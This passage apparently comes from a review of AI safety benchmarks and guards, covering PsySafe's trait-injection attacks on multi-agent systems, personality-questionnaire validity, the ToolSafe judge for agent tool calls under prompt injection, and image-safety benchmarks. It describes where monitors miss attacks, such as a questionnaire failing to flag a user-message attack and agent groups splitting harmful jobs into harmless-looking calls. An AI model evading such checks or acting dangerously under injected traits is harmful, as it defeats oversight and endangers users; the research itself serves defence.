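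Even that figure may overstate how well the questionnaire predicts dangerous behavior. The attack raised both the scores and the danger rates, so data that mix attacked and normal agents would show a correlation even if the score could not distinguish the more dangerous attacked agents from the less dangerous ones. In AutoGen's dangerous tasks, an attack through the user's message alone raised the process rate from 31.2% to 76.9% but the average score only from 31.1 to 32.1, so the questionnaire would have almost completely failed to detect it.

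High scores can also be misleading, because groups of agents with almost the same score can behave very differently. In the tests of different models on the subset, agents based on GPT-4 Turbo averaged 99 on the safe tasks, close to the maximum, but their joint danger rate was 0% in every round. Agents based on an earlier GPT-4 version also averaged 99, but their joint danger rates were between 51.6% and 61.6%. GPT-4 Turbo's agents were still far from harmless, since at least one was dangerous in 83.3% of the tasks.

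The team also concludes that larger open models are riskier because they follow harmful traits more closely. The results for Meta's Llama 2 models only partly support this.

| Llama 2 model | Psychological score, safe tasks | Process danger, safe tasks (%) | Process danger, dangerous tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70.0 | 35.0 | 67.7 |
| 13 billion parameters | 103.3 | 63.3 | 90.8 |
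| 70 billion parameters | 100.0 | 93.3 | 64.6 |

Larger models behaved dangerously more often on safe tasks, but the largest model had the lowest rate of dangerous behavior on dangerous tasks. The scores do not explain the rise on safe tasks well either, because the 70-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 13-billion-parameter one but behaved dangerously much more often.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that psychological evaluation of agents is immature and that an agent with a safe score can still behave dangerously. They call for a specialised judge to replace GPT-3.5, and say it is still unclear how the traits affect agents and how far agents identify with them.

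### Personality tests for models since PsySafe

Later research has tested more directly whether a model's description of itself predicts what it does. The most detailed evidence against this comes from Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models standard questionnaires on personality and self-regulation, then measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (the tendency to adopt a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between traits and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction human studies predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

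Like PsySafe, Han and colleagues used prompts to give models a persona. An agreeable persona greatly increased self-reported agreeableness but had little or inconsistent effect on sycophancy. This seems to conflict with PsySafe, where prompts had a large effect on behaviour. The most likely reason is that PsySafe's prompts pressed agents to apply the traits to the task. When the PsySafe team removed that pressure and kept the traits, the first-round joint rate on safe tasks fell from 50.0% to 1.6%. But the process rate was still 85.0%, so the trait descriptions could affect behaviour without that pressure.

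Some evidence is more favourable to the questionnaires. In the study by Han and colleagues, the largest Qwen model matched the expected direction in 82% of cases, significantly better than chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, which chance could still explain. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes work by Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) on 18 models. For the largest instruction-tuned ones, trait scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures, and persona prompts changed the models' later writing in the expected ways. Writing in character is closer to PsySafe's setting than a card game is, because PsySafe's agents mostly produced text.

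*AI Psychometrics* (2026) also found support for the predictive validity of responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the newer models did better than their predecessors. But this evidence is about the statistical structure of the models' responses, and it is less informative about how an agent acts when it has tools and a goal.

A deeper problem is that the scores may not measure what they are meant to. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to agree with questionnaire items even when the items conflict, and that leading models often give different answers when they repeat a test. The tendency to agree could inflate scores on the dark-triad questionnaire, because agreeing with any item raises the score. But agents that were not attacked scored around 30, so a general habit of agreeing cannot explain the high scores under attack.

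*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. One statistical component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, which suggests that tests designed to measure separate human traits partly measure one shared tendency in models. A high dark-triad score may therefore reflect something broader than the three traits it is meant to measure.

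Han and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These directions correspond to tendencies such as sycophancy or hallucination, and researchers can use them to strengthen or weaken these tendencies while the model runs. This is evidence that some persona-like tendencies have an internal basis that affects output, as PsySafe's hypothesis requires. It does not validate the questionnaire, because a model's answers about itself may not accurately reflect its activations.

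### Checking actions: TS-Bench, TS-Guard and TS-Flow

Li's later work on agents doesn't use personality tests. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead checks what an agent is about to do. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, with Li as third of seven authors and one of three corresponding authors. It covers tool calls, the commands an agent uses to send an email, change a file or run a program. A call can be unsafe because the user asked for something harmful, because an attacker hid instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection), because the tool itself is harmful, or because an ordinary tool receives dangerous inputs.

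The work has three parts. TS-Bench is a collection of logged agent steps, each with a label of safe, controversial or unsafe. Its test portion has 7,188 steps from three public sources. TS-Guard, the judge model, is built on Qwen2.5-7B and reads the user's request, the history so far and the proposed call. It makes three judgements: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. The team trained it with reinforcement learning and this reward:

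Reward = 1 − ⅓ × (number of wrong judgements)

TS-Flow connects the judge, TS-Guard, to the agent. When TS-Guard flags a call as unsafe, TS-Flow adds the judge's explanation to the agent's context, and the agent can choose another action. Some earlier systems stop the whole task instead, which is a serious drawback when a legitimate request involves a document with an injected instruction.

TS-Guard had an F1 score of 0.86 on steps from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection that supplied no training data, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but flagged so many safe ones that its accuracy was only 56%. TS-Guard's score of 0.95 on another source, ASB, is less impressive because the training data included other ASB domains.

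Mou and colleagues report that harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, which most likely means percentage points. Across two agent models and three sets of injection tests, the average attack success rate fell from 69.6% to 5.0%, which is 64.6 points, or about 93% in relative terms. The completion rate for users' legitimate tasks rose by an average of 6.8 points in the same tests, somewhat less than the roughly 10% improvement given in the paper's summary.

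Giving the agent an explanation affected both attack success and task completion. With GPT-4o as the agent in ASB's direct injection test, a system that stopped the task when TS-Guard detected a problem allowed 5.5% of attacks and completed 2.75% of legitimate tasks. TS-Flow allowed 6.8% and completed 18.9%. In a test with a Qwen agent, 26.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.0% succeeded when it received TS-Guard's full output.

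An action check has a practical advantage over PsySafe's questionnaire because it examines the step that would do the harm. It can catch a dangerous call from an agent whose answers about itself look normal, as they did in AutoGen when the attack came through the user's message. It also works without assuming that models have traits. A questionnaire could in principle warn of danger before an agent has proposed anything, but the evidence so far suggests that too many dangerous agents would pass and some safer ones would fail.

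TS-Guard is narrower than PsySafe in other respects. It checks tool calls, while much of the danger in PsySafe lay in text that agents wrote to one another. It also evaluates a single agent's next step, so a group that divided a harmful job into harmless-looking calls could be harder to detect. Mou and colleagues note two further weaknesses, which are that agents sometimes fail to use the feedback and that the team trained TS-Guard separately from the agents.

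## T2ISafety: fairness, toxicity and privacy in generated images

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests text-to-image generators for harmful and unfair output. Li and Zhelun Shi were equal first authors. SALAD-Bench and PsySafe score text, but image generators have to be judged by their images, because a harmless-sounding prompt can produce a violent picture and harmful prompts don't always produce harmful ones. Unfairness is harder to detect because it appears only across many images. One picture of a white man for the prompt "a person who is brave" is unobjectionable, but a hundred in a row suggest that the generator defaults to white men.

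### Three domains, 12 tasks and 44 categories

Like SALAD-Bench, T2ISafety has a three-level taxonomy. The team based it on regulations and on the usage policies of companies such as Midjourney, Stability AI and Google.

| Domain | Tasks | Categories | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Gender, age, race | 11 | 236 |
| Toxicity | Sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity, disturbing content | 22 | 1,787 |
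| Privacy | Public figures, personal identification documents, intellectual property | 11 | 646 |

"Privacy" is a loose name for the third domain. Of its 646 test prompts, 596 concern public figures, copyright or trademarks, and only 50 concern identification documents. A high score mostly means a model avoids recognisable celebrities and brands, and is weak evidence that the model protects private individuals.

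The team collected about 70,000 prompts, mainly from public prompt datasets for image and video generators. Three language models sorted them by unanimous vote, as in SALAD-Bench, and people agreed with about 94% of the labels in a sample. The team kept 2,669 prompts for testing. The fairness prompts follow the pattern "a person who is/has...", completed with a character trait, appearance, activity or disease.

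Other prompts were used to generate training images for a judge, with any safety checkers built into the image generators switched off. Ten people labeled these images and a set of real photographs, 68,000 images in total, in two rounds. Two annotators first decided independently whether an image was safe and, if not, which category it belonged to. If they disagreed on either point, a third annotator labeled it and the majority decided. An image with several kinds of harm was labeled only with the most prominent one, so a judge that names another harm in the same image is counted as wrong.

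### Measuring fairness against an equal split

For toxicity and privacy, T2ISafety reports the safety rate. For fairness, the judge labels the apparent gender, age group and race of the person in each image, and a formula compares the results with an equal split. Let P(x) be the share of images that show group x, and n the number of groups. The entropy H(P) measures how evenly the images are spread:

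H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Entropy is log n when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, equals log n − H(P) when the target is an equal split. Dividing by log n gives a score from 0 to 1:

Normalized KL divergence = 1 − H(P) / log n

Suppose a generator draws 80 men and 20 women. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 1 and H(P) is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 0.72, so the score is about 0.28. The score rises faster as the split becomes more uneven. A 60/40 split scores only 0.03, while a 95/5 split scores 0.71.

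The score does not show which group is over-represented, since 80 women and 20 men would also give 0.28. A score computed across different prompts can also miss stereotypes. A generator that drew only men for "a person who is strong" and only women for "a person who is caring" would score a perfect 0 over the two prompts.

Using an equal split as the target is a value judgement. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, instead compare images with real demographic data, using prompts that mention places, occupations or surnames. They found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented people classified as white more than the other two tested models did. The choice of target can change whether a generator counts as fair. If 80% of the workers in an occupation are women, a generator that draws 80% women matches reality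 but scores 0.28 on T2ISafety's measure. An equal split makes more sense for T2ISafety's own prompts, which name no place or occupation, although the world's population is not equally divided among its racial or age groups either.

The fairness score also depends on the choice of groups. T2ISafety uses two genders, four age groups and five racial groups: Caucasian, African, Indian, Asian and Latino. The judge must place Middle Eastern and mixed-race people in one of the five racial groups, and the score cannot reflect an imbalance within a group.

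### ImageGuard: how the judge works

The team built its judge, ImageGuard, on InternLM-XComposer2, an open model that reads images and text. ImageGuard's instructions contain the category definitions and the required answer format, much like MD-Judge's.

The team made two changes to the model's design and training. The first adds cross-attention to 24 of the model's layers, so that each piece of the text instruction can draw information from the most relevant parts of the image. A learned gate controls how much visual information enters the text. It starts at zero, so the new parts do not disrupt the model early in training. The second change is a contrastive loss, a training penalty that pulls the internal representations of an image and its matching caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The full loss is:

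Total loss = λ × contrastive loss + ordinary next-word loss

The paper gives λ as 0.01 in the main text and 0.1 in the supplement, which complicates replication.

The labeled images are a more important contribution than ImageGuard's design, because training on them produced about 94% of the total gain in overall F1 score. Ordinary fine-tuning on the images raised the score from 0.551 to 0.840. Adding only the contrastive loss brought it to 0.844, adding only the extra attention brought it to 0.858, and adding both brought it to 0.860.

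The next table compares ImageGuard with other models on its own test set and on three outside ones.

| Judge (F1) | T2ISafety toxicity | T2ISafety privacy | UnsafeDiff | SMID | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGuard | 0.779 | 0.875 | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o | 0.470 | 0.356 | 0.625 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.429 | 0.552 | 0.489 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.530 | 0.666 | 0.537 |

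The large leads in the first two columns overstate ImageGuard's advantage. Judges had to name the correct category as well as recognise that an image was unsafe, and only ImageGuard had trained on this taxonomy. On the outside datasets, which are a fairer test, its lead over GPT-4o was between 0.06 and 0.18, and on SMID, a set of real photographs, the open model Idefics2 came within 0.004 of ImageGuard. Specialised judges did better than ImageGuard on the datasets their developers had built. ImageGuard could also classify people by gender, age and race, which the commercial models refused to do.

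### Results for 15 models

Li and colleagues tested 12 diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and three "unified" models that handle both text and images. Much stronger generators have since replaced these models. Better models have higher values on the two safety rates and lower values on the three fairness scores.

| Model | Toxicity safety rate | Privacy safety rate | Race | Age | Gender |
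|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-v1.4 | 0.568 | 0.477 | 0.337 | 0.148 | 0.014 |
| SD-v1.5 | 0.527 | 0.556 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.002 |
| SDXL | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 0.090 |
| SD-v3 | 0.600 | 0.340 | 0.204 | 0.184 | 0.008 |
| PixArt-α | 0.501 | 0.356 | 0.833 | 0.357 | 0.168 |
| HunyuanDiT | 0.531 | 0.509 | 0.752 | 0.266 | 0.339 |
| LlamaGen (unified) | 0.632 | 0.720 | 0.439 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
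| Show-o (unified) | 0.549 | 0.742 | 0.538 | 0.345 | 0.394 |

All 15 models scored worst on race among the fairness dimensions. Even the best race score, SD-v3's 0.204, is what a model would get if one racial group filled 57% of its images and the other four shared the rest equally. PixArt-α's 0.833 corresponds to one group filling about 95%.

But race is also where the judge is least reliable. The team compared ImageGuard's labels with human labels on HunyuanDiT images, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 for gender, 0.44 for age and 0.32 for race. Kappa tends to be low when one group dominates, as one did in HunyuanDiT's images, so the judge may do better on more varied images. Even so, small differences between models' racial fairness scores are weak evidence that one model is fairer than another.

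SDXL led clearly on toxicity, with Playground v2.5 second at 0.642. The results for individual categories are less reliable. All 12 diffusion models scored above 0.91 on hate, but ImageGuard's F1 score was only 0.619 for hate and 0.469 for humiliation, so it may have missed many unsafe images. The paper also gives two hate scores for SD-v1.5, 0.969 and 0.543, without explaining the difference.

Two statements in the paper conflict with its tables. The paper names SDXL as the top performer on privacy, which is true only among the diffusion models, since Show-o and LlamaGen scored higher. It also describes PixArt-α as especially prone to sexual and hateful content, but the model's safety rates in those categories were 0.957 and 0.995. PixArt-α was weak on disturbing content, with a safety rate of 0.151.

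Newer versions were not reliably safer. Within the Stable Diffusion family, the privacy safety rate was 0.477 for SD-v1.4 and 0.340 for the much later SD-v3, the lowest of all 15 models. On prompts about public figures, SD-v3 scored 0.187. One likely reason is that better generators draw more recognisable celebrities, and a likeness too poor to recognise counts as safe. Similarly, small language models score as safer on SALAD-Bench when they produce incoherent answers.

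### Removing unsafe concepts

The team also tested four methods that suppress unsafe concepts inside SD-v1.5, instead of filtering its prompts or finished images.

| Method | Sexual content | Violence | Disturbing content | All toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.391 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.527 |
| ESD | 0.727 | 0.458 | 0.578 | 0.642 |
| SLD | 0.819 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.687 |
| UCE | 0.771 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.711 |
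| MACE | 0.899 | 0.761 | 0.682 | 0.799 |

All four methods helped, most of all with sexual content. MACE worked best, but about one in five images was still unsafe with it, and SDXL produced slightly fewer unsafe images without any of these methods. The experiment used only toxic prompts, so it did not measure whether the methods worsen images generated from harmless prompts.

*InGuard* (2026) addresses that gap with a defence for five newer open models, including Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1. The system classifies the prompt using the generator's internal representation, suppresses directions in that representation that correspond to toxic concepts, and checks the image partway through generation. The evaluation measures both the safety rate and how often the system interferes with harmless requests, but it covers only pornography, gore and intellectual property.

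### Tests of newer image generators

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) used 315 T2ISafety prompts to test Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, and scored the images with the benchmark's judge. Both models refused about 21% of the requests. If refusals count as safe, the safety rate was 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5. Of the images they produced, about 39% of Nano Banana Pro's and 24% of Seedream 4.5's were safe.

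These rates are lower than those of several much older models, but the researchers filtered out the non-toxic prompts, so the comparison is unfair to the newer models. The judge was also trained on images from earlier generators, and its accuracy on these two is uncertain. A test of a model alone is also weak evidence about a product that has safeguards around the model. OpenAI, for example, describes a monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that checks the text and images a user submits, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

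Racial imbalance persists in newer systems. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". A face classifier labeled 96% of the people white. By T2ISafety's formula, each model would score about 0.9 for race, worse than any of the 15 models in 2025, although the prompts and racial categories differ.

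Combining results across prompts can hide gender imbalances. Gemini drew 93.7% women, for a score of about 0.66. GPT Image 1.5 drew 70.6% men, for a score of only 0.13, but this was partly because opposite imbalances cancelled out. Men appeared in 99.2% of its images for "a human being", and women in 72.5% of those for "someone".

Other critics argue that benchmarks like T2ISafety look for the wrong kind of harm, or too few kinds. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers images that are dangerous because of what they help people do, such as a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe medication advice or a forged record. Eleven current generators refused an average of only 2.45% of requests for such images. ImageGuard caught 20.4% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. That was better than most of the specialised detectors in the comparison, but GPT-5.4 with a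 general safety policy caught 62.6%. When the team had GPT-5.4 check separately for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual support for it, the figure rose to 90.8%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in what a judge is asked to look for. Li and colleagues had acknowledged part of the gap in coverage, noting that T2ISafety leaves out misinformation such as deepfakes.

Zhu and colleagues also found that models that followed prompts more faithfully produced more harmful results, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 generators. This fits the explanation suggested above for SD-v3's poor privacy score.

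Two other benchmarks extend the method. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a written reason why each of its 6,432 prompts is risky and uses these reasons to help detect harmful images. *UniSAFE* (2026) adds image editing, including four-turn conversations in which a user moves gradually towards a harmful picture. T2ISafety would miss this gradual approach because it sends one prompt at a time.

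### A dataset that starts from images

T2ISafety begins with a list of risks and finds prompts and images to match, so it can only cover harms that its designers thought of. *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025, with Li as joint first author) reverses this order. Its dataset, RMS, contains 35,610 image-text pairs for models that read images and answer in text. In each pair, the image and the text are harmless alone but risky together. For example, a photograph of a bookstore and a message about heating are each safe, but together they suggest a fire.

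The team had Gemini 1.5 Flash look for hidden hazards in 10,000 everyday photographs and propose an activity that would trigger each one. In a picture taken at a height, for example, the hazard is falling and the activity might be chasing someone. The model then turned the activity into an innocent message. This produced 39 scenarios, which the team grouped into 12 categories and expanded with similar images from a much larger collection. Another model, InternVL2.5-78B, checked that each image and message were safe separately but risky together. People inspected 500 pairs and judged that all met the requirements.

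On a 500-item test, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave safe responses to only 22% of the items, and GPT-4o to 9%. Gemini's lead may be partly due to its role in creating the data. GPT-4o recognised 55.1% of unsafe responses when asked to judge them, so its low score came partly from failing to apply what it could recognise.

Qu and colleagues also propose comparing safety datasets by fine-tuning the same model on equal amounts of each and testing how well it judges examples from other datasets. Training on RMS gave higher accuracy than the alternatives on three of four test sets, but on MSSBench it gave 30.3%, against 37.0% for the best alternative. Its accuracy on the other three was below 30%, so the experiment is better evidence that training on RMS is useful than that it produces a dependable judge.

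Starting from images makes the method less dependent on a fixed list of risks, but it can find only hazards that Gemini detects in the photographs supplied. Coverage is also uneven, with 11,219 pairs for "potential dangers" and 107 for privacy invasion. Because every image and text must be harmless on its own, RMS leaves out subjects such as drugs and gambling, which a conventional list of risks would include.
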